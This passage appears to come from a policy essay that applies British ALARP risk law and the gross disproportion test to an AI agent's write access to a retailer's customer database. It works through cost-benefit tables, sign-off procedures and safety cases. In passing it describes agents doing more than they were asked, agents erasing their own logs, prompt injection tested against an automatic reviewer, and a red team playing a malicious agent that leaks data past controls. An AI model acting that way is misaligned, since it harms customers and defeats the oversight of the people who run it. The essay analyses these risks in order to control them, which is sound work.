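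Experienced users may be replacing approval with supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Supervision could work for an hour of programming, but a deletion that takes a second is over before anyone can interrupt it.

All this evidence comes from software development, and the retailer's staff may be better at spotting a wrong address than programmers are at spotting a bad command. The company can test this by putting drafts it knows are wrong into the queue and counting how many the staff miss.

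### What the published guidance recommends

Most guidance from 2025 and 2026 puts limits on access first. The advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners on least privilege and on eliminating repetitive tasks belongs near the top of the hierarchy. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models, and distinguishes between too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In one of its examples, which is almost the retailer's case, a tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an account that can also update and delete data. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI also advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance. NIST's general catalogue of security controls has included least privilege for about two decades.

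Keeping a person involved when the stakes are high also has broad support. OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents, now mainly of historical interest, suggested human approval for consequential actions. OWASP recommends it for high-impact actions, and Singapore recommends it at significant checkpoints. Despite its experiment, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice and the experiment conflict less than they seem to, because a person who sees three requests a week can investigate each one. However, the poor results from fresh testers suggest that rare requests won't be enough unless they also include an explanation of what will happen.

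The sources disagree about routine actions. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so software now makes most of the decisions users used to make. It left the change optional for large organisations at first, to give their administrators time to review it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar automatic review. Making either one the default fits poorly with the NCSC's advice to first assess how much autonomy a system needs.

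A more basic disagreement is over where agents should be used. The security agencies advise restricting them to low-risk tasks, which would keep the retailer's agent out of the live database, whereas Anthropic presents companies that use auto mode in production as examples to follow. One of them, Adobe, has an agent build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. The agencies' advice probably deserves more weight because they are government bodies with no product to sell, but it is cautious enough to rule out many uses that a company could make safe.

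### Whether a baseline this new is any good

ONR warns that good practice is less helpful in novel circumstances, where it is usually only the starting point for a more detailed argument. AI agents are clearly novel in this sense. Good practice for a chemical plant draws on decades of accidents, and the equipment changes slowly enough for the lessons to stay useful. By contrast, approval of each action became a standard safeguard for coding agents before anyone had published a test of it on this scale. A company that adopted it as good practice in July 2026 would have learned in August that testers using it had missed six out of seven dangerous commands.

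A factory can adopt a standard guard without a calculation because other people have already compared its cost with the injuries it prevents. Hardly anyone has made that comparison for most controls on agents, so skipping the calculation is less justified. HSE also expects good practice to define its scope clearly, and advice to keep "a human in the loop" doesn't specify who should check what, or how closely.

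Much of the baseline predates AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege among their principles for protecting computer systems in 1975. Database administrators have long used separate accounts, restricted logins and backups, and these controls don't depend on an agent's good behaviour. If a login has no right to delete records, a new model can't delete them through that login unless it finds a flaw in the software, so the company doesn't have to repeat the argument every time its supplier releases a model.

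This reply is convincing for limits on access, but those limits don't make the agent use its access well. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. An agent permitted to edit customer records can merge the records of two different people who share a name, and the database will accept the change.

The retailer should therefore adopt the old controls without a calculation: a separate login, a narrow tool, an undo record and a tested backup. Doing less would be hard to justify, particularly for a new grant, where HSE expects current good practice from the start. The company should place less trust in approval requests, AI reviewers and written instructions until it has measured how well they work.

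If the retailer wanted to replace its human reviewer with an AI one, HSE's standard would require evidence that the risk was no greater. Anthropic has some such evidence for coding, including an outside evaluation in which none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 240, and the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. Catching an obviously dangerous command also doesn't show that an AI reviewer would notice a plausible but wrong address. If the retailer's own staff catch most of the planted errors, the AI reviewer has a high standard to meet.

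For a small, familiar risk, adopting good practice may be enough to settle the ALARP decision. If one event could harm many people and good practice doesn't fully cover the situation, HSE expects the duty holder to look for further effective measures and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. Giving an AI agent write access to a million customer records would call for the same approach.

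## The gross disproportion test, worked through for one permission

Once the established controls are in place, the retailer could still have someone approve each change, add a second approver, or refuse write access altogether. It uses the gross disproportion test to decide which of these it has to do.

### The formula

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of draft HSE guidance, sets out the test as a ratio. A company may refuse a measure only if:

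cost of the measure ÷ value of the risk it removes > disproportion factor

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis the factor is 1. With a factor of 3, the company has to spend up to £3 to prevent £1 of expected harm.

The checklist's example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and cause 40 major and 200 minor injuries. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the value of the harm by the likelihood and the number of years gives £8,200 at 2003 values. UKOPA thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. That is very little for an accident that could kill 20 people, because the accident is so unlikely. If the true likelihood were ten times higher, the limit would be about £820,000.

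HSE doesn't accept this calculation as the sole argument for an ALARP decision, or as a reason to skip good practice. The calculation can't justify an unacceptable risk either. The retailer can therefore use it only for measures beyond the baseline, and only for grants that its board hasn't already ruled out.

### What a prevented death is worth

To compare a safeguard's cost with the deaths it prevents, someone has to put a price on preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 is the financial cost, including lost output and legal costs. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more is valued at £45,600.

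HSE explained in 2001, when the figure was about £1 million, that it reflected what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. It isn't the value of any particular person's life. If the average person would pay £10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one death among them. At that time HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it thought people would pay more to avoid them.

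An employer bears about £111,200, or 5%, of the cost of a fatal accident. A firm that counted only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on safety, even if no disproportion factor applied.

A pharmacy could use the official figure directly. Suppose hiring a second person to check the agent's changes to allergy records would cost £40,000 a year. At a disproportion factor of 1, the pharmacy must hire the checker if doing so would prevent at least one death every 57 years. At a factor of 3 the threshold is one death every 170 years, and at 10 it is one every 566 years. Nobody could measure a rate that low, so the pharmacy would have to estimate it from how often the agent gets an allergy wrong and how often such an error kills a patient.

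Most of the harms that could occur at the retailer have no official price. The company can add up redeliveries, compensation and staff time, but it would have to guess how much avoiding a leaked address is worth to the customer. It could ask customers what they would pay to avoid a leak, which is roughly how the government set its monetary value for preventing a road death.

Some safeguards cost most at the start and prevent harm for years. ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), written for the staff of Britain's rail regulator, discounts future costs by 3.5% a year but future safety benefits by only 1.5%, so later benefits keep more of their value. In its example, a £5 million rail scheme prevents the equivalent of 0.6 deaths a year for ten years. After tax, financing and discounting, the scheme costs £6.67 million and its benefits are worth £9.04 million, so it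 passes without any disproportion factor. Discounting makes little difference to the retailer, because it pays the approver every year and the approver prevents harm every year.

### How large the factor should be

No court has set a disproportion factor, and HSE has no formula for one. The usual starting point is evidence that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. According to ONR, he suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high.

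HSE's nuclear inspectors adopted Locke's figures as a starting point, and its hazardous installations staff use a similar sliding scale tied to the tolerability bands. On HSE's scale, the factor is at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable band and falls to at least 1, possibly 2, close to the broadly acceptable band. Between these points, the factor is a matter of professional judgement. At today's prices, a firm near the unacceptable band would have to spend up to £22.6 million to prevent one death, and a firm near the broadly acceptable band about £2.3 million.

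The gross disproportion test conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to reconcile the two in *ALARP*. They point out that some regulators interpret ALARP as requiring improvements whose costs might substantially exceed their benefits. An economist would call that a waste unless the disproportion factor accounts for something the calculation left out.

The disproportion factor could be a margin for error. HSE notes that estimates of how often an accident happens can be ten or more times too high or too low, so a ratio of 2 may not be significantly different from 1. If that is the factor's purpose, a company that measured its risks better could use a smaller one. The factor could also be a deliberate preference for the people exposed to the risk over the firm that profits from it. HSE wants "a transparent bias on the side of health and safety", which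 suggests that the factor should stay above 1 even when the estimates are good. The factor probably serves both purposes. If so, the retailer could justify a lower factor after a year of careful testing, but not a factor of 1, because its customers would still bear a risk that mostly benefits the company.

### Write access in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The operations team has decided to approve fewer, larger changes, so the agent groups its corrections into 20,000 changes a year, averaging about 36 records each. The permission covers the whole customer record. One change in 10,000 causes £50,000 of harm, over and above the mistakes that staff would have made anyway. Suppose for now that all of this harm falls on customers. The expected harm is:

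20,000 × 1/10,000 × £50,000 = £100,000 a year.

One approver costs £40,000 a year and has about five minutes for each change. If that person catches 80% of the harmful changes, they prevent £80,000 of harm a year. The retailer must hire them whatever disproportion factor it uses, since they save more than they cost.

A second approver would also cost £40,000 but would prevent only half of the remaining £20,000 of harm, because two people tend to miss the same plausible-looking errors. The cost is four times the benefit, so the retailer must hire the second approver if the disproportion factor is 10 but may refuse if it is 3.

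The retailer could withhold write access instead. The access is worth £340,000 a year to the retailer, or £300,000 after it has paid the first approver. Withholding it would cost £300,000 and remove the last £20,000 of harm. The ratio of cost to harm removed is 15, so the retailer may grant access even at a disproportion factor of 10.

If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the expected harm rises to £1 million a year and some of the answers change. In the table, the baseline for both the second approver and withholding the permission is that the first approver is already in place.

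| Harmful changes | Measure | Harm removed a year | Cost a year | Ratio | At factor 3 | At factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | First approver | £80,000 | £40,000 | 0.5 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| 1 in 10,000 | Second approver | £10,000 | £40,000 | 4 | May refuse | Must adopt |
| 1 in 10,000 | Withhold access | £20,000 | £300,000 | 15 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | First approver | £800,000 | £40,000 | 0.05 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
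| 1 in 1,000 | Second approver | £100,000 | £40,000 | 0.4 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| 1 in 1,000 | Withhold access | £200,000 | £300,000 | 1.5 | Must adopt | Must adopt |

ALARP differs most from ordinary business practice in the last row. A company using a factor of 1 would grant the access, because it would lose £300,000 by refusing and prevent only £200,000 of harm. At a factor of 3, it must refuse unless the access is worth more than £600,000.

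The retailer placed unrestricted write access at the top of the tolerable band, so it should use a factor close to 10. A factor of 3 would be easier to defend for a narrower grant, such as permission to write to the address field with a cap on the number of records.

### How far to trust the answer

HSE expects a company to vary its assumptions and see whether the result changes, especially if it wants to show that a measure isn't reasonably practicable. UKOPA warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a measure's ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than a factor of three, the case for refusing the measure is not compelling.

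The retailer's case for granting access is weak by this standard, because the ratio for withholding is 15, only 1.5 times a disproportion factor of 10. If the harm rate were 1 in 6,667 instead of 1 in 10,000, the retailer would have to withhold access. By the rule of three, 20,000 clean trials (trials without a harmful change) would rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the agent has only about a 14% chance of completing 20,000 clean trials. With a factor of 3, the threshold is 1 in 2,000. Ruling that out takes 6,000 clean trials, which the agent has about a 55% chance of completing.

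The result also depends on how many harmful changes the approver catches. At a factor of 10, the retailer must withhold access if that share is 70% or less. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment caught under 14% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the ratio for withholding falls to about 3.5. The retailer's approver has much more time for each change, but the retailer should test the 80% catch rate with planted errors before relying on it.

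It is also uncertain who suffers the harm. The disproportion factor applies to harm to other people. UKOPA treats a firm's own avoided losses, such as repair bills, as savings that reduce the cost of the measure, and doesn't multiply them by the factor. Suppose £20,000 of each £50,000 loss falls on the retailer and £30,000 on customers. The second approver then saves the retailer £4,000 and its customers £6,000, so the net cost is £36,000 and the ratio is 6 instead of 4. This split changes no verdict in the table. If the whole loss fell on the retailer, however, the factor wouldn't apply, and adding the second approver would be an ordinary business decision.

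### What to compare with what

Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) describes a choice between a simple, cheap measure and a more expensive one that reduces risk further. The expensive measure may be reasonably practicable on its own, but not once the cheap one is in place.

The starting point also decides whether the retailer may grant write access. With no approver, withholding access would remove the full £100,000 of harm at a cost of £340,000, a ratio of 3.4. That is below the factor of 10, so the retailer would have to refuse. With one approver already in place, the ratio is 15, so the retailer may grant access.

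Official advice doesn't fully settle which starting point is right. HSE wants firms to judge all the options against the same baseline, and won't accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. ONR wants firms to start from the safest option, which here means no write access. In these cases, Oil & Gas UK suggests also considering how certain each measure's effect is and where it ranks in the hierarchy of controls. Both considerations favour withholding access.

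Starting with one approver still seems fairer, provided that the approver catches 80%. The retailer must hire that person anyway, so it shouldn't count the £80,000 of harm they prevent as a benefit of withholding the permission. If nobody has tested the approver, the retailer can't assume that they will prevent that harm, and it should start from no approver.

The retailer should also consider options between full access and none, because ONR expects firms to consider partial options and combinations. Suppose a narrower tool that can't merge accounts would remove £15,000 of the £20,000 of harm left after the first approver, and would cost £30,000 a year in lost usefulness. The ratio of cost to harm removed is 2, so the retailer must adopt the tool at a factor of 3 or 10. A second approver would then halve the remaining £5,000 of harm at a ratio of 16, which the retailer may refuse even at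 a factor of 10. The narrower tool is cheaper and safer than the second approver, but a company that considered the second approver first might hire that person and never consider the tool.

### A published example with weld inspections

There seems to be no published calculation of this kind for an agent's permissions, but there is one for a machine learning model in safety-critical engineering. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) examines when a company should let a model check X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation.

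They define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For each possible state of a weld, they multiply the probability of each output by the cost of the decision it would lead to, and add the results. They trained a model to recognise three kinds of defect and tested it on 246 images. Then they compared three ways of working: an inspector checks every image for £350, the model works alone, or the inspector checks only images in which the model finds one of the two more serious defects.

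| True state of the weld | Inspector checks all | Model alone | Inspector checks serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas holes) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration (the weld doesn't go deep enough) | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The mixed approach costs the least for sound welds and the most for cracked ones. When the model mistakes a cracked weld for a sound one, the image never reaches the inspector, so the company pays for extra inspections without catching the worst errors. If the three defects are equally common, the mixed approach beats full inspection only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The retailer would face the same problem if its agent asked for approval only when unsure, because the approver would never see the changes that the agent was confidently wrong about.

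Di Francesco and colleagues' method also deals sensibly with rare errors. The model correctly identified all 60 test welds that lacked penetration, but the method still allows for a small chance of a miss. On their inputs, that chance accounts for about a third of the £4,502 in the table. A company that used the miss rate observed in the test would have set the chance to zero.

Di Francesco and colleagues then work out how much more testing is worth buying. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107, because it could show that a different way of working was cheaper. They conclude that model risk is ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. That is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a disproportion factor of 1. The British test would require the company to keep paying for tests beyond that point.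 A factor of 3 would raise the limit to about £15,300, but that overstates the limit because part of the £5,107 comes from cheaper inspections, not safer welds.

The example also assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic and chose it because it sets the hardest comparison for the model. Making the same assumption about the person who approves an agent's actions would make human review look much better than the evidence supports. The table of outcomes would also be much harder to fill in for an agent. The weld model can give only four answers and nobody is trying to fool it, whereas an agent with write access can do thousands of different things, some of them at an attacker's suggestion.

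### Lost usefulness as a cost

Nearly all of the £300,000 cost of withholding access is lost usefulness. When Lord Justice Asquith described the sacrifice as money, time and trouble, he was writing about propping a mine roof. No court seems to have decided whether a company makes a sacrifice in the same sense when it forgoes the benefit of a permission it never granted.

Regulators count similar losses. ONR lets a firm count lost profit as a cost, for example when a power station shuts down while engineers install a safety measure. UKOPA includes continuing production losses if a measure slows a plant down, and ORR includes lost revenue if trains run more slowly. These cases concern activities already under way, but the retailer could reasonably argue that refusing an agent a tool has the same effect as slowing down an existing activity.

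The test has to count lost usefulness as a reason against refusing a permission. Refusing takes almost no money or effort, and it always removes some risk. If the retailer had to ignore the usefulness it would lose, it would have to refuse every permission that carried more than a trivial risk.

There are limits on what the retailer may include, though. UKOPA distinguishes lost production from delayed production. Oil that stays in the ground while a platform is under repair isn't lost, so the operator can claim only the cost of the delay. The retailer's corrections are also delayed rather than lost, since staff will make them later from the agent's drafts. The retailer can count the staff hours and the parcels that go astray in the meantime, but not the whole value of having correct addresses.

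Other people's costs don't count either. ORR excludes inconvenience to passengers unless the train company has to pay for it, so the retailer couldn't add the value of the time its customers spend waiting for a correction. It also couldn't argue that it can't afford the measure, because a firm's ability to pay is irrelevant. HSE won't let hoped-for profits from extra sales reduce the cost of a safety measure, since they depend on the market. The same caution should apply when a team claims that a faster agent will win new business. If the team added £500,000 of hoped-for sales to the £300,000, the ratio at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 1.5 to 4, and the retailer could grant the access at a factor of 3.

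The closest official parallel to an agent's usefulness is military. DE&S's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), written for the arm of the Ministry of Defence that buys and maintains equipment, adds "capability" to money, time and trouble. Withdrawing a piece of equipment may itself put people in danger, for example if it protects troops. The forces may therefore go on using it before the permanent fix is ready, but only under strict conditions:

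- They must define the operational need closely and state which uses it doesn't cover.
- They must put in place every practicable interim measure.
- They must have a fully costed programme for the permanent fix, and the risk stops being ALARP if they miss the deadline for financial reasons.

DE&S wouldn't allow this if money were the only consideration. A hospital could make a similar argument for an agent that corrects dangerous prescriptions overnight, when no pharmacist is on duty. The retailer couldn't, because it would lose only money, but it could still apply the same conditions. If the team needs write access before the narrower tool is ready, the company could grant it for address changes only, with an approver, funding for the tool and a date for its delivery, and withdraw the access if that date passes.

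### Removing a safeguard that has become expensive

Suppose the retailer applies a disproportion factor of 10 and hires the second approver, then starts running the agent at night and at weekends. The number of changes stays the same, but the second approver's job now takes three people and costs £120,000. The ratio of cost to benefit rises from 4 to 12, which is above the factor of 10, so a fresh calculation would let the retailer drop the post.

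Safety engineers call this reverse ALARP, and Oil & Gas UK rejects it. Typically, the owner of an old installation argues that a broken safety system isn't worth repairing because the site will soon close. Oil & Gas UK replies that since the owner installed the system, repairing it must be good practice. The owner may leave it unrepaired only if the original reason for it has changed, for example because the hazard no longer exists. ORR is slightly less strict and says only that a cost-benefit analysis shouldn't be the sole justification for removing an existing control.

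HSE tells its staff for hazardous installations that relaxing a control will be exceptional. But it accepts that a firm may drop from a higher standard it set itself to the one ALARP requires, and that it may relax controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is much smaller than people thought. The retailer could use the second exception if it hired the second approver believing the harm rate was 1 in 1,000, and a year of records then showed 1 in 10,000. At a factor of 3, it could let that person go, but it couldn't do so merely because night shifts are expensive.

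Owners of old plants also argue that a new safeguard isn't worth building for the few years that remain. ONR may accept this if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. The same argument is weak for an agent whose model the supplier will replace in six months, because the next model will inherit the permission. The retailer should therefore spread the cost of a safeguard over the life of the permission.

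It makes more sense to treat an agent's first grant of write access as a new activity than as the removal of an existing control, and to apply the rule against reverse ALARP to the controls that come with the access. If the earlier lack of access counted as a control, then building any new factory would also count as removing one. A drawback of the rule is that a company may try fewer safeguards if it expects to have to keep every one it tries.

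### Why the test drifts towards granting

As agents become more useful, refusing them access costs more. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a factor of 3, the retailer must withhold write access unless it is worth more than £600,000 a year. If the access is worth £300,000 in the first year and its value doubles every year, the retailer may grant it in the third year, even though the agent is no safer.

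The ratio drifts when each change becomes more valuable without becoming safer, for instance because the agent now settles the customer's complaint in the same step. If the agent also makes fewer mistakes, the case for granting access is stronger still, but the reduced harm is a good reason for that. If the agent only makes twice as many changes, it saves twice as much money and does twice as much harm, so the ratio stays at 1.5.

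The same pressure applies to human checks, because an approver also delays the agent's work. The first approver prevents £80,000 of harm at the lower harm rate, so at a factor of 3 the retailer must pay up to £240,000 for that check. If the delay costs more than £200,000 a year on top of the salary, the retailer may refuse the check. The rule against reverse ALARP would stop it from removing existing approvers, but wouldn't make it add them for new permissions. The retailer could end up with careful checks on its oldest and least capable agents and none on its newest.

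A profitable oil field has the same advantage over an unprofitable one, and few people would dispute that a valuable activity can justify more risk than a pointless one. The objection is stronger here because the retailer keeps the £300,000 while its customers bear most of the harm, and the formula adds the two together. A larger disproportion factor slows the drift but doesn't stop it. At a factor of 10, the limit in the example is £2 million instead of £600,000, and an agent whose value doubles every year would pass it in the fourth year.

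High earnings can't justify a risk in the unacceptable band, because the board sets that band's limit without considering how much an agent earns. An agent that can erase its own logs or backups stays in the band whether it saves the company £300,000 a year or £30 million. As agents become more valuable, it matters more where the board sets the limit and that it refuses to move it for a very profitable request.

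## Recording who accepts the remaining risk

Suppose the retailer gives its agent the narrower tool, which can't merge accounts, and keeps one approver. On the earlier figures, about £5,000 of expected harm a year remains, and the retailer doesn't have to take any further measures even at a disproportion factor of 10. Somebody now has to accept that risk in writing.

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision. It covers the hazard, the options the company considered, the measures it rejected and why, the residual risk, the person who accepted that risk, and the date or event that ends the acceptance. The rejected measures are especially important under ALARP because a list of the safeguards in place can't show that the company looked for others, which it would have to prove in a British court.

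### The American military's ladder of signatures

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety. Together with the department's purchasing rules, it requires a more senior person to sign to accept a larger risk.

Engineers identify each hazard and rate its severity and probability. They choose measures to reduce the risk, check that the measures work, and rate the hazard again. The most severe category includes any accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and the least severe includes losses under $100,000. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable" over the life of the system. Engineers use a grid to convert each pair of ratings into one of four risk levels.

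| Risk level | Example | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | A fatal accident, rated "occasional" | The head of acquisition for the whole service, such as the Army |
| Serious | A fatal accident, rated "remote" | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium | A fatal accident, rated "improbable" | The programme manager |
| Low | A loss under $100,000, rated "occasional" | The programme manager |

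Someone must sign to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the forces that will use the equipment must also formally agree. Each acceptance covers one configuration and one way of operating, so the same hazard may need one signature for a test flight and another for regular service.

The standard covers financial losses, so the retailer could use its scale. An accident costing $2 million would be a Medium risk if its probability is "remote" and a Serious one if it is "occasional". The programme manager can sign alone for a Medium risk but not for a Serious one, which gives the manager a reason to choose "remote". The British scheme is stricter about the highest risks, because an activity in the unacceptable band must normally stop no matter who is willing to sign for it, while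 the American standard lets a High risk be accepted with a more senior signature.

Software rarely has a meaningful failure rate, so the standard grades it by how much control it has, from full autonomy to no effect on safety. That grade and the severity of a possible accident determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. If they skip the required work, the gap counts as a risk that somebody has to accept. The retailer could treat missing tests the same way. If nobody has practised restoring the backup, the person who signs should have to accept that gap explicitly.

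### Authorization to operate

Civilian agencies in the United States need a signed "authorization to operate" for their computer systems. The procedure follows NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal health insurance agency known as CMS and unrelated to the law firm, applies it as follows:

1. The system's owner assembles a package of documents. These include a security plan, an assessment of how well the controls work, a list of unfixed weaknesses with deadlines, a privacy assessment, and a contingency plan that staff have rehearsed.
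2. Security and privacy specialists review the package and send it to the chief information security officer, who passes it to the chief information officer (CIO).
3. The CIO considers how likely a threat is to exploit the system's weaknesses and how much harm would result.
4. The CIO decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk.
5. The CIO signs an authorization or a denial, and the agency enters it in a central register.

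At CMS, the CIO must sign the authorization for every system, whatever its size or risk, and can't delegate the decision. An authorization usually lasts three years, but it ends early if there is a major change, such as a software upgrade, a new use of the data or a security breach. A new model inside an agent would presumably count as an upgrade, so few agents would go three years without a new decision.

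CMS describes accepting a risk as the right response when reducing it would cost more than its potential impact, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. The retailer's narrower tool costs £30,000 a year and prevents £15,000 of harm, so the retailer could do without it under CMS's rule, but ALARP with a factor of 3 requires it. A company that already has an authorization procedure could keep the paperwork and signatures but would need to change the test the signatory applies.

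### Safety cases

The record of acceptance can be a page long if the argument behind it is written down elsewhere. In many industries that argument is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had meant following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that those rules didn't require developers to assess the safety of the whole system.

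A safety case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. A company that proves it followed a standard must also explain why following the standard makes the system safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a publicly available AI model. Its objective was to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. The argument, based on tests of dangerous capabilities, was that the model lacked the ability to cause such harm. The case covered a year's improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and a limited amount of further training. Beyond either limit, the developer had to prepare a new case. They offered the case as an illustration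 and didn't claim it was sound.

The argument that a model is safe because it can't cause a harm fails once the model can. Later work therefore relies more on safeguards. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for an agent working inside an AI company, in which a red team plays a malicious agent and tries to leak data past the company's controls. Their example is closer to the retailer's problem because it concerns an agent with particular access.

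The argument from inability can still work for a permission, however. The retailer could argue that no model, however capable, can merge accounts with the narrower tool, because the tool has no function for it. The retailer would support this by testing the tool and searching for other routes to the same records.

### Owners, overseers and auditors

Other people need to check the named signatory's decision. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, proposes three roles for AI companies. A risk owner is personally responsible for managing a particular risk. The board oversees senior managers' decisions about risk. Auditors, who are independent of the teams involved and free from pressure by colleagues, challenge those decisions.

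They also want each company to document its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, and turn it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the risk and one for how well the controls work. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the controls must reach theirs, or the company stops development until they do. At the retailer, the thresholds could apply to the share of the agent's changes that are harmful and the share of planted errors that the approver catches.

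The European Union's code of practice already requires something like a record of acceptance for the most advanced models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, what safety margin they used, how they decided to go ahead, and under what foreseeable conditions their justification would no longer hold. They must also assign responsibility for managing the risks and update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The retailer could copy these requirements almost word for word.

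The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and much less specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. One part directly concerns agents' access. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

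The six signatories later agreed dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, and none of the published commitments requires a company to record which safeguards it rejected or who accepted the remaining risk.

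### A record for the database agent

The retailer's record could fit in one table. The figures carry over from the gross disproportion test.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can change live customer records, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions |
| Options considered | Drafting only; unrestricted write access; the narrower tool; one or two approvers |
| Measures adopted | Separate login, narrower tool, limit of 500 records per change, saved old values, tested backup, one approver |
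| Measures rejected | Second approver: £40,000 a year to prevent £2,500 of harm (ratio 16). Withholding access: £270,000 to prevent £5,000 (ratio 54) |
| Residual risk | About £5,000 a year, or one £50,000 error every ten years. No estimate for an attack through an unknown software flaw |
| Accepted by | The director responsible for customer data, who doesn't manage the operations team |
| Lapses | After six months, when the agent's login expires |

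The narrower tool has already made the access £30,000 less useful, so withholding it costs £270,000 here instead of £300,000. The expiry date should apply to the login as well as the document, so that the agent goes back to drafting if everyone forgets to renew the record.

Some events should reopen the record sooner:

- **A new model version.** The old test results no longer apply, and the new model may fool the approver more often. If the approver's catch rate falls from 80% to 68%, a second approver would prevent £4,000 of harm a year. The ratio would then be 10, and the retailer would have to hire one at a factor of 10.
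- **An added tool.** The ability to send email, for example, could turn a mistake in one record into a leak.
- **An incident.** If the estimate is right, the chance of a £50,000 error in the first six months is only about 5%. A single one is therefore good reason to doubt the estimate. A serious failure at another company using the same model should count too.
- **A change of use.** If the retailer starts selling prescription medicines, a wrong address could injure someone, and the figures above leave that out.

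An incident should also suspend the access until someone has investigated. The other three are changes the company can plan, so it can reassess the risk before making them.

### Signing for thousands of grants

A director can think carefully about one database, but a large company might run 500 agents that each request ten short-lived permissions a day. At five minutes per request, reviewing all 5,000 would take about 52 people working eight hours each. If one person signed them all, the signature wouldn't show that anyone had considered the risks.

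The company could approve classes of grant instead. A director might sign once for any agent that uses a particular model and the narrower tool to change up to 500 addresses, for no more than an hour at a time. Software would check each request against those conditions and send any that didn't meet them to a person. CMS does something similar with security controls that several systems share. The CIO authorizes the shared control once, although each system still needs its own authorization.

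Approving classes suits human attention better, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual requests. But the person who signs has to accept the risk of the whole class. At £20 per wrong address, one grant puts £10,000 at stake. If 50 such grants are active at once and a faulty update affects them all, the loss could reach £500,000. A manager authorized to accept a £10,000 loss shouldn't be able to approve that class. The record therefore needs to state how many grants can be active at once and which other permissions an agent in the class can't hold.

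The software that sorts the requests should follow fixed rules wherever possible. If an AI model decides which requests belong in the class, an attacker can try to manipulate it, and the director has in effect delegated the decision to that model. Teams will press for broader classes, because requests outside them have to wait for a person. Each extension should require a new signature and a new estimate of the total risk.

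Classes work well for narrow, repetitive permissions but badly for requests such as "run whatever code the task needs", because nobody can describe the worst plausible result in advance. A person should decide on those requests individually, even if that means granting far fewer of them.

### How sign-off fails

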